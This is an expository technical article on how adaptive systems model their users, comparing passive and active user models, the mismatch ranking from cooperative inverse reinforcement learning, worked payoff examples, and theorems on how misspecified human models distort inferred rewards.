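# When an adaptive system is wrong about its user: passive and active user models, mismatch, and mixture models as a hedge

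## What a user model is, and how it can be wrong

An adaptive system, such as a recommender, search tool, robot helper or language-model assistant, changes what it does in response to the person using it. It can't observe what the person wants. It records clicks, answers, movements and requests, and it needs an assumption that links those responses to preferences. This assumption is the user model, which gives the probability of each response for each set of preferences a user might have. If the model is wrong, the system can draw false conclusions even from accurate records.

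Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, studied a small search game that shows the difficulty. A person has a target word, and a program tries to find it by asking, one word at a time, whether that word is relevant to the target. The person can answer only yes or no. If the program asks about a word that is a poor match, the literal answer is no. But a person who has some idea of how the program picks its questions may say yes to steer it towards neighbouring words, where the target lies.

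The paper gives a numerical example with ten options in a row, including two clusters of good options, one better than the other. The program first asks about option 6, which has a reward probability of only 0.06. A user who merely reports will almost always answer no. A user who looks one question ahead should answer yes, because that makes the program more likely to try the better cluster next.

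### From a response back to a preference

To learn anything from the yes, the program has to run its user model backwards, from response to preference. The tool for this is Bayes' rule. With θ for the user's preferences and y for the response:

P(θ | y) = P(y | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(y | θ′) × P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability the system gave to those preferences before the response, and P(θ | y) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The sum runs over all candidate preferences and makes the posteriors add up to one. P(y | θ) is the user model, and the response affects the posterior only through this term.

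Suppose the target is equally likely to be close to the word in question or further off in the same direction. A user who only reports says yes with probability 0.90 if the target is close and 0.06 if it is further off. (The 0.06 is from the example above; the other figures are for illustration.) After a yes, the probability that the target is close is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.06), or 94 per cent. A user who steers is likely to say yes in both cases, with probability 0.95 if the target is close and 0.90 if it is further off. The probability that the target is close is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent. Depending on the user model, the same answer either nearly settles whether the target is close or barely changes the probability. If the user was steering, the 94 per cent figure is wrong about what the user wants, but the search may still go well because the user was counting on that error.

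### Passive and active users

A passive user reports or acts on preferences without trying to influence the system, while an active user chooses responses for their effect on what the system learns or does next. In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019), a passive user's feedback depends only on the current item, while an active user's also depends on the item the user expects to come next. *Modeling needs user modeling* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2023) describes a viewer who clicks "like" partly out of taste and partly to influence later recommendations. An active user need not be an opponent. In the word game, for example, finding the target is the shared goal of the person and the program.

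A passive-model system interprets every response as coming from a passive user, and an active-model system interprets every response as coming from an active one. Since users can also be passive or active, there are four pairings of system and user.

| | Passive-model system | Active-model system |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive user** | Matched pairing: the system takes a report for a report | Mismatch: the system takes a report for a deliberate signal |
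| **Active user** | Mismatch: the system takes a deliberate signal for a report | Matched pairing: the system takes a signal for a signal |

Mismatch means that the user behaves differently from the system's user model. Misspecification is the same fault seen from the side of the model.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the grid with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on grass. The robot sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a passive person takes either route equally often, so seeing them on the pavement is only weak evidence that grass is off limits. It raises the probability from one half to two thirds. An active person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot with an active model concludes that grass is certainly off limits. That conclusion is too strong if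 the person is passive. A robot with a passive model watching an active person is instead less certain than it should be, which is the less harmful error under the conditions of a theorem proved in the paper.

"Matched" means only that the system is right about the user. In both papers, the active user plans as if the system had a passive user model, and the active-model system assumes that the user plans this way. An active user and an active-model system are therefore matched, even though the user is wrong about which model the system has. One could add further layers, starting with a user who plans for the active-model system.

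Each research group has its own vocabulary:

| | Peltola and colleagues | Milli and Dragan |
|---|---|---|
| Passive user | naive teacher | literal human |
| Active user | planning teacher | pedagogic human |
| Passive-model system | teaching-unaware learner | literal robot |
| Active-model system | teaching-aware learner | pedagogic (elsewhere "pragmatic") robot |

Some papers number the kinds of user instead, but their numbering differs. A level 2 user is passive in Çelikok et al. (2019) but strategic in Çelikok et al. (2023).

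### Bandits, planning and noisy choice

The word game is an instance of the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a row of slot machines. At each step the system picks one of several options, the "arms", and receives a reward, here 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, so the system has to balance trying uncertain options against returning to good ones. A common way to do this is Thompson sampling. The system draws one set of preferences at random from its posterior, picks the option that would be best if those preferences were true, updates the posterior on the answer, and repeats. The chance that it picks an option therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that the option is the best one.

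An active user has to plan, and the standard model of a planning problem is the Markov decision process. It specifies the states, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A solution is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Peltola and colleagues treat the user as the agent and the bandit system as the user's environment. The state is the history of questions and answers, the action is the user's next yes or no, and the state changes when the system updates and asks its next question. The value of an answer, written Q, is the total reward the user can expect from giving it and then answering as well as possible.

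People do not always find the best answer, so most user models add noise through the softmax rule:

P(y) = exp(β × Q(y)) / Σ exp(β × Q(y′))

Here β is the optimality parameter. At β = 0 the modelled user answers at random, and as β grows the user comes closer to always picking the best response. If yes is worth 1 and no is worth 0, the user says yes 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this rule, which it calls Boltzmann-rational choice, as a common form for many kinds of human feedback.

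The rule can describe both passive and active users, because they differ in the reward that goes into Q. In Milli and Dragan's experiments, the passive person's reward is the points in the task. The active person's reward is those points plus a bonus at each step, equal to κ times the increase in the probability that a robot using the passive model gives to the true objective, where κ sets how much teaching matters to the person.

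A system with an active user model can learn a lot from one answer. Peltola and colleagues consider two unrelated options, the first better than the second. A user who wants to steer the system does best to answer yes to the first and no to the second. A system with a passive model must ask about both several times before it can rank them. A system with an active model and a very large β needs only one question, because it interprets a yes to either option as meaning that option is better than the other.

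Inferring the reward behind a person's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) note in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* that, for any observed behaviour, one can construct a reward function that makes it optimal, so the difficulty is identifying the right one. Çelikok and colleagues (2019) call the problem ill-posed unless the system accounts for how the person plans. A designer therefore has to assume some user model, even if they never state it.

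A system can hedge against choosing the wrong user model by using a mixture, which averages two or more candidate models. It can learn the mixing weight α, the share given to the active model, from the user's answers. In simulated word searches, such a mixture performed nearly as well as matched pairings.

### Where the distinction came from, and how interfaces use it

In human-computer interaction, the passive/active distinction began as a criticism of recommenders and retrieval systems. Peltola's workshop talk *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems* objected that these systems treat users as a passive source of data, although users form a mental picture of the system and plan around it. The 2019 paper by Çelikok and colleagues traced the idea of a forward-looking user to Newell and Simon's 1972 theory of human problem solving.

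Roboticists came to user models through learning from demonstration. They usually assumed that people act nearly optimally for the task itself, which is reasonable for a car that learns by observing ordinary drivers. Milli and Dragan cite 2016 experiments by Ho and colleagues as evidence that this assumption can fail when people know that someone is learning from them, because they then choose actions that show the objective clearly, even when simpler actions would complete the task.

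Current assistive interfaces often contain an explicit user model. Gori and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps a user move a cursor to one of several targets. In its one-line user model, the user presses towards the target with probability 1 − ε and the wrong way with probability ε. After every press, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities over the targets, then sets the next cursor movement to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. This model is passive because the modelled user never considers what the assistant will do next.

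Gori and colleagues want designers to treat the user and the assistant as two agents, because a model that treats the user as part of the environment cannot represent strategic adaptation. But they concede that the full two-agent problem is intractable, often even for small cases. They expect that a deployed assistant will most likely use a single-agent model with built-in assumptions about the user, so those assumptions need to be good.

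A user model can also be used to train an adaptive system before real people use it. In *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, Liao, Belo and colleagues (2025) simulate users by varying the parameters of established models of pointing and typing. They train an optimiser on these simulated users before it adjusts a virtual-reality keyboard for real people. Because real people may differ from the simulated ones, a detector estimates how unfamiliar the current user is, and the method uses that estimate to set how much weight to give the trained strategy relative to a standard one.

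### The ways a user model can be wrong

A system that mistakes a passive user for an active one, or the reverse, is wrong about the user's strategy, which is how their preferences turn into responses. Mistaking a short-sighted planner for a far-sighted one is the same kind of error. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested such errors in simulation and found that using a default softmax model made inference far worse when people were irrational in some other way.

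A user model can have the right strategy but the wrong noise level. Suppose yes is worth 1 more than no under one hypothesis and 1 less under another. A single yes then multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 2.7 if the system assumes β = 1, and by 148 if it assumes β = 5. A system that sets β too high therefore treats an accidental answer as strong evidence, while one that sets it too low learns little from a clear answer. In many of the tests in *Human irrationality*, assuming the right kind of irrationality with the wrong parameter still gave much better inference than the softmax default, which suggests that getting the parameter wrong often does less harm than getting the kind of irrationality wrong.

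A user model can also be wrong about which options the user considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they prefer flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. When a user does something the model had ruled out, the system can detect the error and fall back on a safe default. The robot can't detect its error this way because the packet the shopper bought was among the options in its model.

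A system can also be wrong about what an active user believes. Active users try to steer the system based on what they think it believes, so Sammie Katt and Samuel Kaski, in a paper in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe a user by their preferences, their objective and their estimate of the system's current beliefs. If that estimate is wrong, a well-meant answer pushes the search the wrong way, and a system that assumes the estimate is correct will also misread the answer. Modelling such false beliefs can help. In a user study of teaching in *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught more informatively when the learning agent estimated where they were mistaken about it and adapted its feedback.

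Finally, the model may assume that a user's behaviour stays fixed. Users learn how a system works, refine their goals and change their minds, and Çelikok and colleagues (2023) list this among the open problems of user modelling. A passive user can become an active one during a session. Language-model assistants have a similar problem. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) argues that they tend to treat a user's intent as already settled, coherent and stable when it is still taking shape.

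These faults can look alike from the outside. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves for one simple class of models that observation alone cannot separate the effect of an unknown environment from a distortion in how the person takes in evidence. For another class, where the distortion depends on what the person already believes, the paper shows that interventions, such as withholding a reward and watching the reaction, can identify the distortion. This guarantee holds only if the assumed class contains the true model, and the paper names strategic behaviour and changing goals among the causes that the class may leave out.

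## Theory: which mistaken assumption costs more

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the formal setting in which roboticists argue about passive and active user models. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Sharing the reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to write either aim into the game. The paper proves that doing the task well, as if the robot weren't there, is generally not the person's best strategy.

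*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) concluded that robots need game theory combined with models of human cognition. In practice that meant an active user model, in which the robot expects the person to teach. Milli and Dragan then asked what happens to such a robot when the person is not teaching.

### The ranking and its proof

Write U(H, R) for the payoff that a user policy H and a system policy R earn together. H0 is the passive user and H1 the active user. R0 is the passive-model system and R1 the active-model system. The definitions build on one another, starting from H0. R0 is a best response to H0, meaning that no other system policy earns more with a passive user. H1 is an "improving response" to R0, meaning that with this system it earns at least as much as H0 would. R1 is a best response to H1. For every game with a shared payoff, it follows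 that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

An active user with an active-model system does best, followed by an active user with a passive-model system, a passive user with a passive-model system, and finally a passive user with an active-model system. Each inequality in this ranking has a one-line proof.

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is a best response to H1. This needs a system that can find the best policy against an active user, and a user model that describes that user correctly, noise included.
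2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 is an improving response to R0. The active user may be irrational in any way at all, so long as steering this system goes no worse than leaving it alone.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is a best response to H0. This needs the same two things as the first line, with a passive user in place of an active one.

The inequality between the two mismatches, U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), follows from the second and third lines alone. The second line changes the user while keeping the system fixed, and the third changes the system while keeping the user fixed. The same argument works at higher levels of mutual reasoning, for any user and the next more sophisticated one. The payoff U can be either the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the system's estimate of the user's objective.

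The proof depends on the system and the user sharing the same payoff. The first and third lines compare the system's payoffs, and the second compares the user's. If a recommender earns money from viewing time while the viewer wants good films, these payoffs differ and the inequalities no longer form a chain.

### Inferring too little and inferring too much

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees someone walking on the pavement. With a passive model of the person, it raises the probability to two thirds, and with an active model it becomes certain. If the person is in fact active, the robot with the passive model updates in the right direction but not far enough. A passive person takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is open, so the robot with the active model can become certain that the grass is off limits when it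 isn't.

The second error is also harder to undo. Suppose the same passive person crosses the grass the next day. The passive-model robot correctly lowers its probability of "off limits" from two thirds to zero. The active-model robot had already ruled out "allowed" and must now rule out "off limits" too, so it has no hypothesis left. Adding noise to the user model prevents this, but then the robot's belief depends on which of the two walks it treats as the person's bigger mistake.

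Whether overconfidence hurts performance depends on the robot's task. If the robot only has to name the more likely answer, starting from even odds, both robots name the same one. They are right every time with an active person and 75 per cent of the time with a passive one, so the ranking holds, with ties for first and third place, and only the person's behaviour matters. Overconfidence can hurt when the robot is able to ask before crossing, because it might well ask if it is two-thirds confident but has no reason to if it is certain.

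### How large the differences are

The ranking shows which mistaken assumption is worse but not by how much, and the difference can be tiny. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game about office supplies in which a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

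A person with θ = 0.52 illustrates the middle inequality. If passive, this person makes two paperclips. The passive-model robot infers only that θ is above one half and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or 47.8. If active, the person makes one of each. The same robot infers that the person values both equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The active person's own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the total is more than 3 higher.

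But this helps only when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average payoff is 69.3 with an active person and 69.0 with a passive one, whichever user model the robot has, so all four pairings are within half a per cent of each other.

In other games the gaps are wide. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a simulated person and a robot cook together. The payoff is 1 if they make the dish the person wants and 0 otherwise. In one version the dish is either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). A passive person who wants soup may start with any ingredient, and the robot often can't tell which dish it is for. An active person starts with tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing for a turn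 if they want a sandwich, because the ingredients of a sandwich also go into soup.

With three ingredients, the matched active pairing always made the right dish, while the matched passive pairing failed up to half the time. In another test with four recipes, the success rate was above 90 per cent when the person behaved actively, about 70 per cent when the person was passive and chose perfectly, and about 40 per cent when the person was passive and made mistakes.

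These last figures average over robots trained on different models of the person, so they show how much the user's behaviour matters but don't isolate the loss from either mismatch. The active person also differs from H1, the one in the ranking. Malik and colleagues' active person follows the best joint strategy with a robot that expects signals, whereas H1 plans for a robot that does not.

### When the active user misjudges the system

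The middle inequality holds only if the active user does better than a passive one would with the actual system. A user who plans for a different system may not. In the kitchen, suppose the person waits one turn to signal "sandwich" and the robot has a passive model. Under that model, an idle turn is a mistake whichever dish the person wants, so the robot learns almost nothing from it. A passive person would have used the turn to prepare some meat or bread. If the lost turn matters, the order of the two middle pairings reverses.

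The possible harm depends on what the user is wrong about. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) proved two theorems about a teacher with a mistaken picture of the learner. They had tutoring software and human students in mind, but the mathematics also applies to a person teaching a machine. The learner gives each hypothesis a weight, and an example that contradicts a hypothesis multiplies its weight by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that reduces the learner's error to a target ε.

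If the teacher is wrong about the learner's starting weights, the harm is limited. When every estimate is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true weight, the learner's error is at most (1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁) times the target error ε. For estimates within 20 per cent of the true weights, the error is therefore at most 1.5 times the target.

A mistake about the learning rate has no such limit. However small the mistake, there are problems on which the learner ends with an error of at least one half, no better than tossing a coin. In practice, this happened mainly because the teacher stopped at the wrong time. A teacher who believes that η is 0.9 expects two contradicting examples to cut a wrong hypothesis to 1 per cent of its weight. If η is really 0.5, the hypothesis keeps 25 per cent after two examples and takes seven to fall below 1 per cent. Devidze and colleagues suggest watching the learner's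 actual progress to decide when to stop. Their theorems compare a misinformed teacher with a well-informed one, so they show that teaching can fail, but not that it does worse than no teaching.

People misjudge machine learners. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people in three groups taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle. The robot learned only from sets of three tokens. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it that colours must differ. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, and the group averages were between 2.1 and 2.3.

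Even so, people who got no feedback on their teaching reached 68 per cent of the maximum score. Those who were told after each attempt whether the robot had learned anything reached 73 per cent. Those whose feedback compared what they had meant to teach with what the robot had learned reached 81 per cent, although they did not rate their own understanding any higher. People with a poor understanding of the system could therefore still teach it usefully, though with considerable room for improvement.

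A system can misjudge what kind of message a user's response is. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* used two experiments with a virtual animal-training task to test how people expect a learner to interpret feedback. People used rewards and punishments to comment on single actions. A standard reinforcement learner would misread this feedback because it tries to maximize its total reward.

A system can reduce such errors by showing what it has learned so far. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 87 people to teach a virtual learner to sort objects into bins. In one condition, the learner started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, unknown to the teachers. When the learner moved to the bin that was its best guess before each correction, people gave more examples of the rule it was missing, and it learned the task better. Everyone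 taught without this feedback first, so practice could explain part of the gain, but an unbiased learner showed no gain, which counts against that explanation.

When the learner could not represent one of the sorting rules, the feedback gave people a more accurate idea of the learner's limits but did not help it learn. People may also adjust without that feedback. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) suggests that teachers depart from their preferred strategies when these don't fit how the robot learns.

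None of these studies compared a misinformed active user with a passive one, so it is still unknown how often the middle inequality fails. In Milli and Dragan's data from people, the middle inequality held and the first one failed.

### A ceiling on what a passive model can learn

Defenders of active models can accept the ranking and still point to cases where a passive-model system stays wrong whatever the user does. One example is a small block-building game in which the user places one block and then the system places one. Under goal A, both blocks belong at the side; under goal B, one belongs at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns the pair 1 and each wrong one loses 1, which gives these payoffs:

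| | System places at the side | System places on top |
|---|---|---|
| **User places at the side** | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 2 |
| **User places on top** | A: 0, B: 2 | A: −2, B: 0 |

A passive user with goal A always places at the side. With goal B either place will do, so the passive user picks one at random. Let b be the probability that the system gives to goal A beforehand. After seeing a block at the side, a passive-model system gives goal A the probability

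b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

The grass example used this calculation with b equal to one half, and the answer was two thirds. The result is an upper bound because it assumes a user who never makes mistakes. With a less reliable user, the same block would raise the probability by less. More generally, if the passive user has k equally good actions under one goal and m under another, an action that suits both multiplies the odds on the first goal by at most m/k.

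When b is below one third, the ceiling is below one half, so the system still acts as if the goal were B. A user who wants A then cannot get the payoff of 2, even though both players want it. If the user places at the side, the system places on top, and the payoff is 0. If the user places on top, the system is certain of B and places at the side, and the payoff is again 0.

The ceiling applies to a single observation. If a user with b = 0.2 faced the same choice three times and placed at the side each time, the system's belief would rise from 0.2 to one third, then one half, then two thirds. The problem is therefore worst where users get few chances to act before the system does something that matters.

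### The remedy and its conditions

An active-model system avoids the ceiling because the user can signal the intended shape by choosing between the two places. A block at the side means A and a block on top means B, so the system can complete the right shape in either case. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) gives an abstract case with the same structure, in which one example fits two concepts and another fits only the second. If the teacher and learner reason independently, the teacher cannot reliably convey the first concept. If each allows for the other's reasoning, the probability the learner assigns to the first concept after seeing the shared example rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6 over successive rounds of reasoning and tends to 1.

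In the block game one round of such reasoning is enough, provided that the user is close to perfectly rational. The same holds for any game that meets two conditions, and such games are called action-separable:

- For each goal, the active user's best actions must differ from the best actions for every other goal, so that a single action identifies the goal.
- Signalling must be free: after the signal, the pair can still earn as much as if the system had known the goal from the start.

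When both conditions hold, the active user and the active-model system earn the most that any pair could, so neither can gain by changing strategy. A program can check the conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

The first condition is demanding because each goal must have at least one action of its own, so there must be at least as many user actions as goals. In the word-search game, where the user can answer only yes or no, a single answer could separate at most two goals.

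Less obviously, the code emerges only because the user allows for a system that is not perfectly rational and sometimes fails to act on its beliefs. An active user plans for a passive-model system. If that system always acted on its beliefs, the user would have no reason to signal. With b = 0.2, a user who wants A would get 0 from either placement, and a user who wants B would get 2 from either. Allowing for occasional failures makes one placement slightly better than the other.

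As slips become rarer, that difference shrinks and the user must choose more precisely. Suppose the system the user has in mind has an optimality parameter β of 1. With the payoffs above, the user then needs a β of about 7 to pick the right signal at least 95 per cent of the time. If the system's β is 10, the user needs a β of about 1,160 to do the same. When the user's β is below that level, the block is a much weaker signal than an active-model system assumes.

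Wang and colleagues prove that cooperative inference is stable when the two sides' starting beliefs differ slightly. A passive user is a larger departure from the cooperative assumption, because that user isn't trying to communicate with the system at all.

### The four payoffs

The block game lets us put a number on each place in the ranking. The figures below are calculated from the payoff table, not taken from a published result, and assume b = 0.2 and a user and system that never slip. The active user follows the code, which carries no penalty.

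If the user places a block at the side, the passive-model system places one on top, and if the user places a block on top, it places one at the side. The active-model system always places its block at the side, because that completes A if the user placed theirs at the side and B if the user placed theirs on top.

| Pairing | Payoff if the goal is A (probability 0.2) | Payoff if the goal is B (probability 0.8) | Average |
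|---|---|---|---|
| **Active user, active-model system** | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| **Active user, passive-model system** | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| **Passive user, passive-model system** | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| **Passive user, active-model system** | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

In the last row, a passive user who wants B places at the side half the time. The system interprets this as a signal of A, so the payoff is 0 instead of 2.

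The payoffs follow the order that Milli and Dragan proved, with a tie in the middle because steering does nothing for a user whose system is stuck at the ceiling. Their warning is right, because with a passive user the active model lowers the payoff from 1.6 to 1.2. The reply is also right, because with an active user the active model raises the payoff by the same 0.4, from 1.6 to 2.0.

For any b below one third, the active model gains 2b with an active user and loses 1 − 3b with a passive one, so the gain and loss are equal only at b = 0.2.

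| Prior probability of goal A | Gain from the active model with an active user | Loss from the active model with a passive user |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **0.2** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **0.3** | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **0.5** | 0 | 0 |

When b is above one third, the two systems make the same moves, so the choice of model makes no difference. With either system at b = 0.5, an active user earns 2 and a passive user earns 1.5.

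At b = 0.3, wrongly assuming a passive user loses 0.6 relative to what the same user would have earned under the correct assumption, while wrongly assuming an active user loses only 0.1. The theorem's ranking still holds, because the first mismatch earns 1.4 and the second earns 1.3. But that ranking compares an active user with one system to a passive user with another, and a designer chooses only the system. The designer therefore needs to compare the losses, which the theorem doesn't rank.

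If the middle inequality holds, the passive-model system's worst case is at least as good as the active-model system's. The passive-model system never scores below U(H0, R0) with either user, while the active-model system can fall to U(H0, R1), which is never higher than U(H0, R0). A designer who mainly fears the worst outcome should therefore assume a passive user. A designer who cares about the average needs to know how many users are active and how much the choice of model matters for each kind of user, or else needs a system that can hedge between the two models.

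## Theory: how errors in a user model distort the preferences inferred from it

Real users differ from any model of them, passive or active, in many small ways. A designer needs to know whether a slightly wrong user model leads to inferred preferences that are slightly wrong or badly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a theorem for each possibility.

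In this setting, a list of numbers θ describes a person's preferences. The system picks the θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable under its user model. This method, maximum-likelihood estimation, gives a single best guess instead of a posterior distribution. Below, θ* stands for the true preferences and θ̂ for the inferred ones.

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the user model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

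D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the person gives response y, and q(y) is the probability in the user model. The divergence is zero if p and q agree on every response and infinite if the person can give a response the model rules out. If a person says yes 80 per cent of the time and the model predicts 70 per cent, the divergence is 0.0257. In the word game, a passive model gives a 6 per cent chance of a yes to a poor match, while a steering user may say yes 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is then 2.2, so mistaking an active user for a passive one is often a large error by this measure.

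### How a tiny error can ruin the inference

The negative theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a joystick. Take any user model, any set of observations and any limit on the divergence, however small. There is then a possible person who stays within that limit in every state, but whose true preferences are about half the parameter range away from the inferred ones. The proof constructs this person from the data:

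1. Run the system's inference on the observations to get θ̂, and choose a θ* far away from it.
2. Imagine a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts unless their preferences are θ*. With those preferences, they are also strongly drawn to a tiny interval around each observed action.
3. Given this person's real behaviour, θ* explains the observations best. The system doesn't know about the quirk, so it still infers θ̂.
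4. Narrow the intervals until the person hardly ever acts inside them. The divergence shrinks towards zero, but the inference stays just as wrong.

In a version of the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, favouring high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. The system observes one choice, 0.99, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but a quirk makes the person a billion times more likely to choose a number within a trillionth-wide interval around 0.99. They would choose a number in that interval about six times in 10,000. The divergence is about 0.01, less than half the divergence in the 80 and 70 per cent example.

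Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the actions the system happens to observe. But the theorem rules out any guarantee based only on a small KL divergence.

### When small errors stay small

The positive theorem adds a condition, strong log-concavity. For every response, the logarithm of its probability must curve downwards as θ changes, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Each response then has a single peak, one value of θ that explains it best. If this holds for both the person's policy and the user model, then

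expected ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average D(person ‖ model)

The average runs over the states the person visits, with the model evaluated at the true preferences.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. The system chooses θ̂, the θ that minimises the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. Log-concavity ensures that, at a distance d from θ̂, this divergence is at least (c/2)d² above its minimum. The minimum can't be negative, so the divergence at the true θ* is at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². Multiplying by 2/c gives the bound. This argument needs log-concavity only for the user model. The published proof also uses log-concavity of the person's own policy, and its last step treats a term as a KL divergence when it isn't one.

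For example, suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question where yes is worth θ more than no, θ lies between −2 and 2, and the model is the softmax rule with β = 1. The curvature is then P(yes) × P(no), which is at least 0.105. If the model predicts 70 per cent yes at the true preferences, θ* is 0.85. If the person says yes 80 per cent of the time, the system infers that θ is 1.39. The squared error is 0.29, within the bound of 0.49.

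Log-concavity fails when an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where moving up from the centre is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. If the person moves up, θ could plausibly be in either range, and a slight error in the model can shift the estimate from one to the other. Steering might create the same pattern, since a person may say yes because a word is close or because it leads somewhere useful.

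### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested several other departures from the softmax model, though not active users. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated that risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In all three, the error in the inferred value grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

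The paper also bounds the divergence in terms of the bias itself, but only very loosely. If a person has wrong beliefs about where moves lead, the bound multiplies the size of that error by 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)². Here γ is the discount rate, meaning that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. With the grid's five actions, reward of 3 and γ of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000. The simulations are therefore much stronger evidence than this bound that such biases do limited harm.

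The other tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from the player's behaviour. Simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning produced results similar to those from the grid tests.

Ten people then played a simplified version, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a near-optimal pilot as the system's user model and gradually mixed in the imitated human policy. As the human share rose, the error in the inferred position fell. This is encouraging, but the mixing moved the user model directly towards the correct one, and a designer trying to improve a user model would not know which direction that was.

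### Errors that a user model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the user model do no harm even when the system considers every possible reward function. They assume unlimited data and use two standards of success. The stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while the looser one requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies.

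Write f for the user model and g for the way the person really turns rewards into behaviour. Provided that f meets the chosen standard when it is correct, it tolerates g exactly when

g = f ∘ t

where t is a change to the reward function that preserves the ranking, or the best policies under the looser standard. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with equivalent preferences.

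A wrong optimality parameter, β, passes the stricter test. A person with β = 5 and reward R behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and reward 5R, so a system that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 5 will infer rewards five times too large but still rank them correctly. A wrong β can still do harm when the system has only a few observations.

Under the looser standard, the softmax model tolerates anyone who might take any action but is most likely to take the best ones, for example someone who takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. A model in which people always act optimally tolerates no error under either standard.

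Active users can fail even the looser test, which requires equally good actions to be equally likely. In the grass example, an active person who is allowed to walk on the grass always does so, although the pavement is just as good. After many such walks, a softmax system with a passive model would infer that this person prefers grass.

### Errors that are fatal

A wrong discount rate fails both tests. Suppose a person can reach a destination directly, for a reward of 1, or by a detour of two legs that earns nothing. They discount at 0.90 and choose the direct route, but the system assumes 0.89. At the assumed rate, their behaviour perfectly fits a reward function that gives −178 for the first leg of the detour and 200 for the second, because the detour is then worth −178 + 0.89 × 200 = 0, less than the direct route's 1. But at the person's real discount rate, those rewards would make the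 detour worth −178 + 0.90 × 200 = 2. The system can therefore infer a reward function under which this person should take the detour they avoid.

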